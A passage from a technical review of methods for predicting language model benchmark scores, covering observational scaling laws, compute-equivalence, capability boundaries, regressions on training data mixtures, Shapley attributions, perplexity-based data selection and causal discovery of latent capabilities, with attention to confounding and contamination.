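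The evidence is more limited for agents, which are models that act over many steps. The data covered only 27 instruction-tuned models. The researchers held out the top 10% on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The law accurately predicted their scores from much weaker models. When the researchers held out 20% on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

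The last test was of chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without it and another to scores with it. At the compute of Llama-2-7B, the curves give 6% without it and 17% with it. At ten times that compute, the level of Llama-2-70B, they give 17% and 61%. Taking the most common answer from five attempts adds about one point at the lower compute level and five at the higher.

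This part of the study does support a causal claim. The researchers ran the same models with and without chain-of-thought, so for each model the difference in score is an effect of the prompt. The evidence on why the effect is larger for some models is only observational, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways.

### Equivalent compute

The law also gives a way to express a model's capability as an amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a reference family, in their case Llama 2, would need to match the model. Solving the family's equation for compute gives

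log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (P − b_f) / w_f.

Suppose the reference family's fit is P = 0.5 × log₁₀(C) − 11, and a new model has P = 1. Then the logarithm of its equivalent compute is (1 + 11) / 0.5 = 24, so it matches a reference model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the new model used 10²³ FLOPs, it reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute.

The calculation compares two complete training recipes, so the tenfold gain may not reflect a more efficient training algorithm. It could come from better data, a better architecture, practice on questions like those in the benchmarks, or any mixture of these.

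The size of the advantage also depends on the reference family. Suppose a second family has the fit P = 0.25 × log₁₀(C) − 5. A model with P = 1 matches 10²⁴ FLOPs in both families, but a model with P = 0.75 matches 10^23.5 FLOPs in the first and 10²³ in the second. The same gap between the two models therefore corresponds to a factor of about 3 in compute in the first family and 10 in the second.

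A family's compute efficiency also depends on the task. Phi-1.5, a small model from a family trained on synthetic text, scored 44% on MMLU, the same as Llama-2-7B, with about 1/72 of the compute. But on XWinograd, a set of pronoun puzzles in several languages, it scored 51%, close to chance, while Llama-2-7B scored 75%. The MMLU comparison also overstates Phi's efficiency, because its compute total excludes what another model used to generate the synthetic text.

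### Predicting a model that nobody has trained

Since the observational law needs a model's benchmark scores, it can't help a developer decide whether to train the model in the first place. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, designed a scaling law for this purpose. (The name is a pronunciation of SSLaws, short for Skills Scaling Laws.) They assume that a few latent skills determine all the benchmark scores, and that each skill follows

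skill = a_f + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D),

with N and D again standing for parameters and training tokens. Only the starting level, a_f, differs between families. The other constants are shared, so one small model is enough to place a new family on the curve. If that model's skill is half a unit above what the curve predicts for an average family, Sloth adds half a unit to its prediction for every larger model in the family.

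Sharing constants reduces the number that must be estimated. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, Sloth has 159, compared with 396 for a simpler law that treats each benchmark separately. Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on one family at a time, using only that family's smallest model and the data on other families. Its errors were often smaller than those of the alternatives.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of Sloth's creators, added an uncertainty range to each prediction in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. To calculate these ranges, they treat each family's starting level as a random draw from a bell curve. They fitted their framework to 285 models in 170 families, counting tuned versions as separate families. Nearly all of the 95% ranges for held-out models contained the true score, though the ranges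 for GPQA and MuSR were wide. To avoid the rotation problem, they chose four benchmarks in advance and assumed that each measures exactly one skill.

Both teams then used their formulas to advise developers on how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. This is a question about intervention, and their answers differ greatly.

| Study | Skill | Budget (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens |
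|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Reasoning, including mathematics | 1.9 × 10²³ | 72 billion | 0.45 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.8 billion | 15 trillion |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Knowledge and common sense | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.2 billion | 15 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues | Common sense | 2.5 × 10²³ | 180 billion | 0.24 trillion |

For a model with good common sense, the second team recommends a size about 80 times larger than the first team does. The two teams define the skills somewhat differently, which may explain part of the contradiction. They do agree on a large model for the logic puzzles in BBH, which Maia Polo and colleagues include under reasoning. Every recommendation in the table is also at the edge of the range that the team allowed, which suggests that the formulas have no well-determined optimum within that range.

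A more basic problem is that public models provide little evidence about the separate effect of tokens. All three sizes of Llama 2 were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and all eight of Pythia on 0.3 trillion, so most of the variation in token count is between families. Maia Polo and colleagues give every family its own freely estimated level, which removes fixed differences in quality between families but leaves little variation in token count to learn from. Cai and colleagues can also learn from differences between families, but only by assuming that a family's level is unrelated to its models' sizes and token counts. If developers who use more tokens also use better data, their formula will attribute some of the benefit of better data to token count.

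The published standard errors don't account for this risk. For mathematics, Cai and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.77 for tokens, with a standard error of 0.09. That standard error reflects uncertainty about the association, which may differ from the effect of adding tokens.

Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions is more informative, because both start from the same pretrained model. Maia Polo and colleagues found that tuning strongly improved instruction following in every family they plotted, while its effects on reasoning and knowledge were mixed. Cai and colleagues compared Yi-1.5 with its chat version and found that instruction following was again the skill that clearly improved.

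### The best scores at each level of compute

These methods predict typical scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how high a model can score after good post-training, given the compute used to train its base model. For each benchmark, they fit a sigmoid to the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. They call this curve a capability boundary.

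The fitting method adds 0.98 to the total penalty for a model one point above the curve but 0.02 for a model one point below it, so about 2% of models lie above the fitted curve.

The single best score would be a worse target, because it tends to rise with the number of attempts and can depend on one odd model. For example, a model called Benchmaxx, tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best model from the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues note that an isolated score like this can reflect leaked test questions or tuning for the benchmark, but they did not investigate the cause in this case.

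At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundaries are 83% for IFEval, 56% for MMLU-Pro and 54% for MATH. To test whether these estimates hold over time, the researchers divided the Open LLM Leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary in one period and checked how many of the next period's models exceeded it. For BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many later models exceeded the boundary.

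An error of up to two points is large when only 2% of models should exceed the boundary, because it means that anywhere from none to 4% did. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid missed by an average of 2.2 points and a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6, so including compute helped modestly. The periods were also only about three months apart. Better evidence comes from more than a thousand further models, released up to March 2026, that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves. Even the best of these generally stayed below the old boundaries, except for some on MATH.

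### Why the boundary in mathematics moved

In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest releases in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models had almost reached the maximum score on MATH, but larger models kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

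Something other than model size must have raised the scores. Better post-training is a likely cause, since tuned models score far above their base models on MATH but only slightly above them on MMLU-Pro. Newer small models may also have trained on more tokens. If so, the analysis by size counts some of the benefit of extra compute as progress over time. Developers may also have prepared their models better for this kind of test.

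Zhang and colleagues used the AIME 2025 mathematics competition to test for contamination, one form of preparation. Only models released from 6 February 2025 onward could have trained on its questions. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and checked whether these later models did better than predicted. Across 90 models, they found a small improvement that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

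This is weak evidence against contamination. The researchers acknowledge that a modest effect could have gone undetected. All the models came out after MATH-500, so some may have trained on its questions. If later models were more likely to have done so, their inflated MATH-500 scores would hide a similar inflation on AIME. A positive result would have been ambiguous too, because a new training method might help more with competition problems than with older ones.

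The boundaries are also weaker evidence about the effect of compute than one would expect from the number of models. Tuned versions of one base model all have the same pretraining compute, and only 26 base models had ten or more descendants in any of the four periods. The slope of a boundary therefore comes mainly from comparing a few dozen pretrained models, which also differ in data, architecture and age. It may differ from what one developer would gain from extra compute alone.

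### Coding scores and agent performance

The observational law makes each prediction from a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and the weights look like a guide to training. For AgentBench, HumanEval has the largest weight. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability is important for agents. This seems to imply that teaching a model more code will make it a better agent.

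The formula gives HumanEval a weight of 2.63, with scores measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model scores 30% on AgentBench and its HumanEval score rises by 30 points while its other scores stay the same, P rises by 0.79 and the formula predicts an AgentBench score of 48%.

But the weights are poor evidence of causes. GSM8K has a weight of −0.42 for AgentBench and +2.28 for AgentBoard, though mathematical ability is unlikely to make agents worse on one test and much better on the other. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has by far the largest weight, 34.3, though teaching a model to resolve pronouns in several languages is not a sensible way to improve its subtraction. Winogrande, a set of similar pronoun puzzles in English, has a weight of −8.0 in the same formula.

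These odd values arise because the researchers estimate one weight for each of the three components and then use the PCA to spread those weights over all the benchmarks, rather than estimating each benchmark's weight separately. HumanEval can therefore get a large weight just because its scores vary with something else that helps agents. In this data GPT-4 led on coding, general knowledge and agent tasks, which a larger budget could also explain.

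Real training also changes more than one score. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on about half a trillion additional tokens, mostly code. Compared with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the instruction-tuned Code Llama of the same size scores 27 points higher on HumanEval, but 13 points lower on MMLU and 23 lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The HumanEval gain alone would raise P by 0.72. Including the losses on the other benchmarks (except GSM8K, which has a small weight) reduces the rise to 0.16. For a model at 50% on AgentBench, this lowers the predicted gain from 17 points to 4.

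Even the smaller figure is only a prediction. The two models differed in instruction tuning as well as in the amount of code, and the formula may not hold for a deliberately specialised model. Measuring how code affects performance on agent tasks would require an ablation that varies the amount of code and tests the resulting models on those tasks.

### When a prediction survives a new recipe

The predictions stay accurate for a new training recipe if it affects the hard task only through the skills that the input benchmarks measure. Suppose that among existing models, ten extra points on a coding benchmark go with five extra points on an agent test. If a developer improves its pretraining data and this raises the coding score by ten and the agent score by five, the formula still works, even though nobody had used that data before. The later releases that Ruan and colleagues tested seem to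 have followed this pattern.

Another developer trains its model on short programming puzzles. The coding score rises by ten but the agent score doesn't change, so the prediction is five points too high. A third developer trains its model directly on long tasks with tools. The agent score rises by 20 and the coding score hardly changes, so the prediction is far too low. Developers increasingly train models on agent tasks, so a formula fitted to the models of 2023 and 2024 could easily underestimate agent scores in the same way today.

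Predictions from compute alone are less reliable, because they will be too low for any recipe that gets more performance out of each FLOP. This happened with the boundary in mathematics. Results on knowledge tests were more stable, perhaps because post-training adds little to what a model learned in pretraining.

Benchmark scores can be hard to predict from compute even when the training recipe stays the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why pretraining loss follows scaling laws closely while scores on particular tasks often do not. One reason is multiple-choice scoring. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. It is right if the other three options get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets 45%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both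 cases because it depends only on the 40%. Predicting the benchmark score therefore also requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers, which a smooth loss curve doesn't show.

The observational law partly avoids this difficulty by starting from benchmark scores, which already reflect such effects. That helps explain why it predicted better than compute did in Ruan and colleagues' tests. Relying on scores also limits the law's usefulness to developers, who must choose the data, the architecture and the amount of compute before they know the scores.

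## Regressing scores on training decisions

Researchers can also predict scores directly from the decisions developers make before training. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded how developers had made 92 open base models released from 2019 to 2024, and used those records to predict the models' benchmark scores. They then trained small models to check two of the patterns they found.

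### Turning models into rows of data

The 92 models range from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All are dense transformers, the standard design in which every parameter is used to process every token. Liu and colleagues left out fine-tuned and merged models, and any model without published parameter and token counts.

For each model, they recorded about a dozen architectural features, such as the type of positional embedding (the part of the network that encodes word order). They also recorded the number of training tokens and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing in the data.

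Many developers don't publish those shares, so the researchers estimated them from what the models write unprompted. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text and collected 5,000 to 10,000 continuations. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would write code about as often as code appeared in that data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the texts into categories. Its labels matched a human's on 86% of the 258 documents checked.

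The researchers checked the estimates on models trained on three open datasets. The correlation between the estimated and true shares was 0.92 for web pages, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. Three datasets provide only about three true values per category, however many models were trained on them, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The study's main result on code uses documented shares, but its result on web text depends on these estimates.

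### How much the extra features help

A decision tree sorts models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters, and predicts a score for each resulting group. Liu and colleagues used boosted trees, which add together 50 or 100 small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees can pick up thresholds and combinations that a straight line would miss, but they extrapolate poorly to models larger than those in the data.

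One predictor used only parameter and token counts. A second started with those two and added other features one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the error most, until no addition reduced it further. The researchers measured error by threefold cross-validation. They divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees to two groups, predicted the scores of the third, and repeated this until they had predicted every group.

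| Benchmark | Error when guessing the median | Parameters and tokens only | With extra features | Reduction from extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MathQA | 7.57 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Errors are in percentage points, except for MathQA, which uses hundredths of a Brier score, a measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced error by 3 to 28%. Scale accounted for most of the total reduction in error. On HellaSwag, for example, knowing the parameter and token counts removed 8.3 points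 of error, and adding the other features removed another 0.75.

Some of that improvement could come from the selection procedure. With dozens of features and only 92 models, a few useless features will reduce the error by luck, and the procedure keeps the features that reduce it. The researchers repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds and got p-values as low as 10⁻²². But every repetition used the same 92 models, so although the p-values show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, it may not hold for other models.

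The features chosen for MMLU give reason to doubt that the procedure identifies causes. Liu and colleagues tested MMLU both without examples in the prompt and with five. For the version without examples, the procedure selected the type of normalization, the activation function and the share of code. For the version with five, it selected six features, none of which were those three. The questions were the same, so the causes of success are unlikely to have been completely different.

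### When relatives fall on both sides of the split

Liu and colleagues describe ordinary cross-validation and don't mention keeping model families in the same fold. Their list has 17 Pythia models, and eight sizes appear twice, once trained on the original data and once on a copy with duplicates removed. In a random three-way split, when one model of such a pair is held out, the other is in the data used for fitting about two-thirds of the time.

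Suppose family A has 10% code in its training data and scores five points above what its size predicts because of careful filtering that nobody recorded. Family B has 30% code and scores five points below. If the fitting data include members of both families, a tree can split at 20% code and predict the scores of held-out models from both families perfectly, reducing the error from five points to zero. A new developer then releases a model with 10% code and poor filtering, which also scores five points below what its size predicts. The tree's prediction is ten points too high, twice the error from using size alone, because the share of code only identified the family.

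Holding out whole families would fix this. Otherwise, the reported errors may reflect how well the predictor fills in missing members of known families, which is easier than predicting a new developer's model. The scale-only predictor could benefit too, because a token count can also identify a family, so it is unclear how much of the 3 to 28% would remain if whole families were held out.

### What a Shapley value measures

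Boosted trees have no simple weights to read, so Liu and colleagues interpreted them with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In this case the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one model's predicted score and the average prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the formula for SHAP, the most popular version:

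prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p,

where φ_j is the contribution of feature j. To calculate it, one reveals the model's features one at a time, notes how much the expected prediction changes when feature j appears, and averages that change over every possible order.

For a linear predictor the calculation is short. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Suppose the predictor is

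score = 30 + 10 × size + 0.4 × code,

with an average size of 2 on some scale and an average code share of 15%. The average prediction is 56. A model with size 3 and 25% code gets 70, of which 10 × (3 − 2) = 10 points above the average come from size and 0.4 × (25 − 15) = 4 from code.

Suppose that code has no effect, and that the coefficient of 0.4 arose because developers who used more code also filtered their text better. The Shapley value of code is still 4. It accurately describes how the predictor computed 70, but adding ten points of code would not raise the score. Shapley values don't remove confounding, which here comes from filtering.

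The answer also depends on which version one calculates. Suppose all large models have a high code share and all small ones a low share, and a predictor that uses only size gives large models 60 and small ones 40. The "interventional" version changes each input separately, so it attributes a large model's ten-point lead over the average entirely to size. The conditional version accounts for the fact that a high code share implies a large model. Code then gets ten points if revealed first and none if revealed second, for an average of five.

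*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the gap between the versions can be large when features are correlated, as they usually are, and advises researchers to state which one they used. Liu and colleagues call theirs simply SHAP values. The word "interventional" can also mislead, because the intervention changes the predictor's inputs and doesn't involve training a language model with a different recipe.

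### Code, web text and architecture

Apart from scale, the share of code in the training data had the most influence on predicted scores. A larger share raised the predicted score on HumanEval and lowered it on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The gains on HumanEval became large above roughly 20 to 25% code, where predicted scores on language tests also began to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend 15 to 25% as a compromise. Earlier controlled experiments had suggested 25% but had not tried the values just below it.

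Few general-purpose models have very high code shares. The models built for code in this dataset include Salesforce's CodeGen family, PolyCoder and 220-million-parameter models that the team trained. The penalty above 25% could therefore partly reflect how developers of coding models treat the rest of their data. The shares also add up to 100%, so a developer who raises the code share must lower the share of something else. Replacing books might have a different effect from replacing web pages, and a plot of Shapley values against code share doesn't distinguish the two.

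Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. This may be because the web is full of misconceptions. It may instead be because models such as Phi, which trained on synthetic text and write fewer web-like passages, also differ in many other ways.

The effects of architecture were small. Liu and colleagues also checked these effects for publication bias, which arises in many fields because small studies get published only if they find a large effect. Their method, PET-PEESE, fits a curve to the estimated effects and their standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero, which a perfectly precise study would have. After this correction, rotary positional embeddings, which encode positions as rotations, were associated with scores 1.5 points higher (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2). RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization, was associated with scores 2.3 points higher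 (0.9 to 3.8).

According to the paper's summary, rotary embeddings perform better than learned ones, in which the network stores an adjustable vector for each position. But the corrected estimate for learned embeddings is 5.4 points, with an interval from −7.2 to 17.9, so the corrected figures don't show which type performs better.

PET-PEESE also can't correct for models that developers never released. If laboratories shelve their weak models with rotary embeddings, the missing models inflate the apparent advantage of rotary embeddings on every benchmark, however precise the estimate. The inflation therefore remains when PET-PEESE extrapolates to a standard error of zero. The method doesn't adjust for differences in data mixture either, or for the tendency of newer models to combine newer architectures with better data.

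### Testing the patterns by training

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims need experiments, and they trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the data mixture. In one set of runs, they varied the share of code and measured the loss on the correct answers, where lower is better. They used loss because models this small get too few answers right for accuracy to be informative.

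| Code share | HumanEval | LAMBADA | Winogrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 | 2.300 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 | 2.293 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 | 2.295 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 | 2.295 |

The runs are consistent with the regression's finding that code helps with programming, and most of the benefit appears by 20% code. On the language tests, the mixture with 10% code did best, which fits a trade-off but doesn't show that 15 to 25% is harmless, let alone helpful. The differences are tiny, though. LAMBADA's loss rises by 0.6% between 10 and 30% code. Winogrande's rises and then falls, which looks like noise, but one run per mixture isn't enough to measure it.

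The results for 25% and 30% are identical to three decimals on three of the four benchmarks, which is surprising for models trained on different data. On the fourth, ARC Challenge, the loss rises from 3.651 at 25% to 3.967 at 30%. The second number is exactly the Winogrande result for the same model, so it may be a copying error.

All of the mixtures had between 10% and 30% code, so the experiment couldn't show whether some code is better than none for language tasks, or whether the penalty grows at high shares. A proper test of the recommended range would need mixtures at both extremes and several runs of each mixture.

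The web experiment was also inconclusive. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.4% with 50% and 28.0% with 90%. The direction matches the regression, but the drop is only about seven questions out of 817. When measured by the gap between the probabilities of true and false answers, the 50% mixture did best and the 90% mixture worst.

The runs were also much shorter than those behind the regression, whose models mostly trained on 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. The team stopped each run at 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its learning-rate schedule. This matters because *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely alter how benchmark performance scales.

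### Choosing training data from other developers' models

The share of code is a very coarse description of a dataset. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, studied 9,841 individual websites. They didn't need to know what any model had trained on, because anyone can measure an open model's loss on a page of text. (Perplexity is another way of expressing that loss.)

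They took 90 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and measured each one's loss on every site. Then they looked for sites where models with low loss also had high benchmark scores. To score a site, they took the difference between the loss ranks of each pair of models, counted it as positive if the model that did better on the benchmark had the lower loss and negative otherwise, and added up the results. Suppose models A, B and C finish first, second and third on a benchmark. If their losses on a site, from lowest to highest, are also in the order A, B, C, the site scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the order is A, C, B, it scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and if the order is C, B, A, it scores −4.

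The method takes all the text from the highest-scoring site, then the next, until it reaches the desired number of tokens. In the main experiments, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like the selected ones. The choices can look strange. The top ten sites for ARC Easy, a set of science questions, included those of an optometrist, a veterinary hospital and two children's hospitals, and the top ten for SciQ, another science test, included those of a florist and a wedding business.

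A correlation between a site's loss and benchmark scores doesn't mean that training on the site would help, because better models have lower loss on nearly everything. A model's average loss over all sites predicted its benchmark scores almost as well as the weighted selection did, accounting for 91% of the variation on LAMBADA, compared with 93%. But the method ranks sites against one another, so an advantage that good models have on every site doesn't affect which sites it chooses. Finding out whether the remaining differences contain useful information requires training a model.

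Thrush and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, changing only how the tokens were chosen. They ranked seven selection methods on eight benchmarks, with 1 as the best. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for random pages and 4.5 for DSIR, which picks pages with phrases similar to the benchmark's. A hand-designed quality filter did slightly better, at 1.375, but only after the researchers manually matched its language to each benchmark.

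Before running larger experiments, they published a plan that committed them to reporting failures. The experiments combined 22 benchmarks and used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method beat the hand-designed filter when selecting from raw web data, and its advantage grew with model size. It brought no benefit when selecting from data that others had already filtered heavily.

The team could have predicted that failure from the correlations. In the filtered data, every site's correlation with the benchmarks lay between 0.23 and 0.33, so the sites differed little. In the raw data, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. The team used its own training and evaluation code because the planned software wouldn't run easily on its machines, and it selected from a tenth of the planned data pool because it lacked disk space. Both changes applied to all the methods, so the comparison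 between methods is still fair.

### What the training runs add

The 90 leaderboard models are no better as a statistical sample than the 92 in the regression. They cluster by family, and many are versions of a single Pythia model saved at different points in training. This would undermine a causal claim based on the correlations alone, but not the training comparison. Thrush and colleagues trained each new model from scratch and changed only its data, so the comparison can show whether a dataset works even if the reasons for choosing it were poor.

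The experiment tested the selection as a whole, so it supports the claim that this way of choosing data improves scores at these sizes. It doesn't show that the florist's website helps with science questions. Testing each site separately would take almost 10,000 training runs, and removing one site would probably change the scores too little to detect. Leaderboard data is most useful when there are too many possible causes to test one by one.

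To judge the observational step fairly, we also need to compare it with other ways of choosing what to test. Thrush and colleagues did this by including random pages and rival filters. Liu and colleagues tested only two patterns from their regression, and earlier experiments had already suggested one of them. Their runs give some support to the trade-off between code and language, but little evidence that the regression reliably identifies which other choices matter.

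*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) predicts the results of training runs from records of earlier ones, using TabPFN, a ready-made model for tables of numbers. Li and Liu registered a forecast for the Marin Hero Run, a public training run of a 535-billion-parameter model, before its results were known. An accurate forecast would show that old records can predict a new run at that scale. To test whether the records can also predict the effect of a training decision, Li and Liu would need to register forecasts for two runs that differ only in that decision.

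## Learning a causal graph of capabilities from fine-tuned models

Leaderboard data might also show how abilities affect one another, for example whether better instruction following makes a model better at mathematics. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to find out. It concludes that general ability improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematics. The mathematical theory behind the method is solid, but it needs assumptions that leaderboard data probably violates, and the paper's fine-tuning experiment only partly supports the conclusion.

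### Comparing models that share a base

Jin and colleagues started with 4,576 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version. The leaderboard's base-model column often lists a model that was itself fine-tuned, so they tried to trace each model back to its original base from its name or, failing that, from its architecture and parameter count. They succeeded for 3,360 models.

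The base model is a confounder because a stronger base raises scores on every benchmark. Comparing only models fine-tuned from the same base removes this confounder. These models share the same pretraining data and compute, whether or not the developer disclosed them, so their scores differ mainly because of fine-tuning.

Three principal components account for about 97% of the variance across the whole leaderboard. To test whether the same three fit every base model, the researchers ran a separate PCA for each of the eight most common ones and measured the distance between the results, where 0 means that two sets of components capture the same patterns. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were all within 0.03 of one another. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were at least 0.23 away from all five. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is thus far from the larger ones,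 so base models in the same family don't necessarily have a similar structure.

These differences affect how accurately missing scores can be estimated. The researchers hid some of the scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and estimated them using either the whole leaderboard or only the models with that base. They did this for all 20 ways of choosing three benchmarks to leave complete. Using only the models with that base gave lower errors in 19 of the 20 cases, and in one case cut the typical error from 12.4 points to 7.0.

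### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each quantity, with its direct causes on the right-hand side. In a linear model with three abilities, the equations are

z₁ = a × e₁

z₂ = w × z₁ + b × e₂

z₃ = u × z₁ + v × z₂ + c × e₃.

Each e is a source, meaning everything that directly affects that ability apart from the other abilities. The weights w, u and v are the strengths of arrows in a graph, with v belonging to the arrow from z₂ to z₃.

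These equations are causal because they also apply to interventions. For models built on Llama-3-8B, Jin and colleagues estimate b at 24 and v at 0.27. If fine-tuning raises e₂ by one standard deviation and leaves the other sources unchanged, z₂ should rise by 24 points and z₃ by 0.27 × 24 ≈ 6.5 points. Raising e₃ should change only z₃.

Nobody can observe the abilities or the sources. The researchers assume that each of the six benchmark scores is a weighted sum of the three abilities. They try to recover the abilities, their order and the arrows from the scores alone.

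### How the algorithm finds an order

The first step is to apply independent component analysis (ICA) to each base separately. ICA finds weighted sums that are fully independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, whereas PCA's components are only uncorrelated. Suppose two sources are independent and evenly spread, so that a plot of many models fills a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that are still uncorrelated, but the square is now a diamond, and an extreme value of one means the other must be near zero. Only the original axes are independent, so ICA avoids the rotation problem of factor analysis, provided that the sources don't follow bell curves. Two bell curves of equal width would form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle.

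The next step compares the bases. Suppose there are only two abilities, g and m, which we can observe directly, and that g affects m with a weight of 1 in one base and 2 in another. ICA then finds these sources:

| | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | g | m − g |
| Base 2 | g | m − 2g |

The formula for the first source is the same in both bases but the formula for the second changes, which shows that g comes first. If m came first, its source would be a multiple of m alone in both bases, and neither formula has that form. With only one base, either order would fit.

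With three abilities, the algorithm, called hierarchical component analysis, finds the formula that all the bases share, removes its contribution from the remaining formulas and repeats the comparison. ICA returns the sources in no particular order, so each base has six possible arrangements, and the algorithm tries all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations for the four bases.

Real data never fits perfectly, so the method picks the combination with the lowest "inexactness". For each base model, it averages the share of each fitted source's variance that comes from the other independent components. The highest of these averages is the combination's inexactness, which is 0 for a perfect fit.

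### What the method assumes

The scores must depend on the abilities in the same way for every base model. If Qwen models lost marks on a mathematics test because of how they write their answers, and Llama models didn't, the same mathematical ability would produce different scores. The algorithm could then produce different causal weights for the two when only the formatting differs. The relationship between abilities and scores must also be linear, which is doubtful for a base model that scores close to zero on a benchmark.

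The assumption that the sources are independent is harder to defend. A team with good data and experienced engineers will probably improve both instruction following and mathematics. The arrow between the two abilities would then include some of the team's effect on both. Controlling for the base model doesn't help, because many teams fine-tune the same base.

Jin and colleagues raise a related concern about their simpler estimate of the effects of fine-tuning. After adjusting for pretraining compute, they found that fine-tuning changed scores by an average of +13.9 points on IFEval, +3.7 on MATH and −4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They warn that these are causal effects only if different base models receive similar kinds of fine-tuning. If people choose Qwen when they want to build a mathematics model, for example, the estimates are wrong.

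The method also needs at least as many bases as abilities, with causal weights that vary enough between them. If g affected m equally in both bases of the example, neither formula would differ between the bases, and either ability could come first. The causal order must be the same in every base, and the graph can't contain loops. The no-loops assumption excludes van der Maas's theory, in which abilities strengthen one another. The proof also requires that no two sources have the same distribution, because the algorithm could otherwise confuse them.

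Finally, the algorithm assumes that every earlier ability may affect every later one. It searches for the best order but doesn't test whether any arrow should be removed, so two abilities that are correlated for some other reason will still get an arrow between them.

### What remains ambiguous

Even if all these assumptions hold, the data do not fully determine the abilities. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) prove in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that data of this kind can reveal the graph, but that each recovered ability may be mixed with the ones before it in the graph, and that no method can avoid this mixing with such data.

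In the leaderboard study, the arrow from the second ability (z₂) to the third (z₃) has a weight of 0.27 for Llama-3-8B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. If we replace z₃ with z₃ − 0.4 × z₂, the new equations fit the scores equally well, but the weights become −0.13, −0.09, 0.19 and 0.14. So we can conclude from the data that the weight is higher for the Qwen models than for the Llama models, but not that it is positive for the Llama models.

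Jin and colleagues choose the mixture in which each ability follows a single benchmark most closely. Their third ability is then almost identical to the MATH score, so the weights have a clear meaning as effects on that score, but not as effects on an underlying mathematical ability.

### The three abilities in the graph

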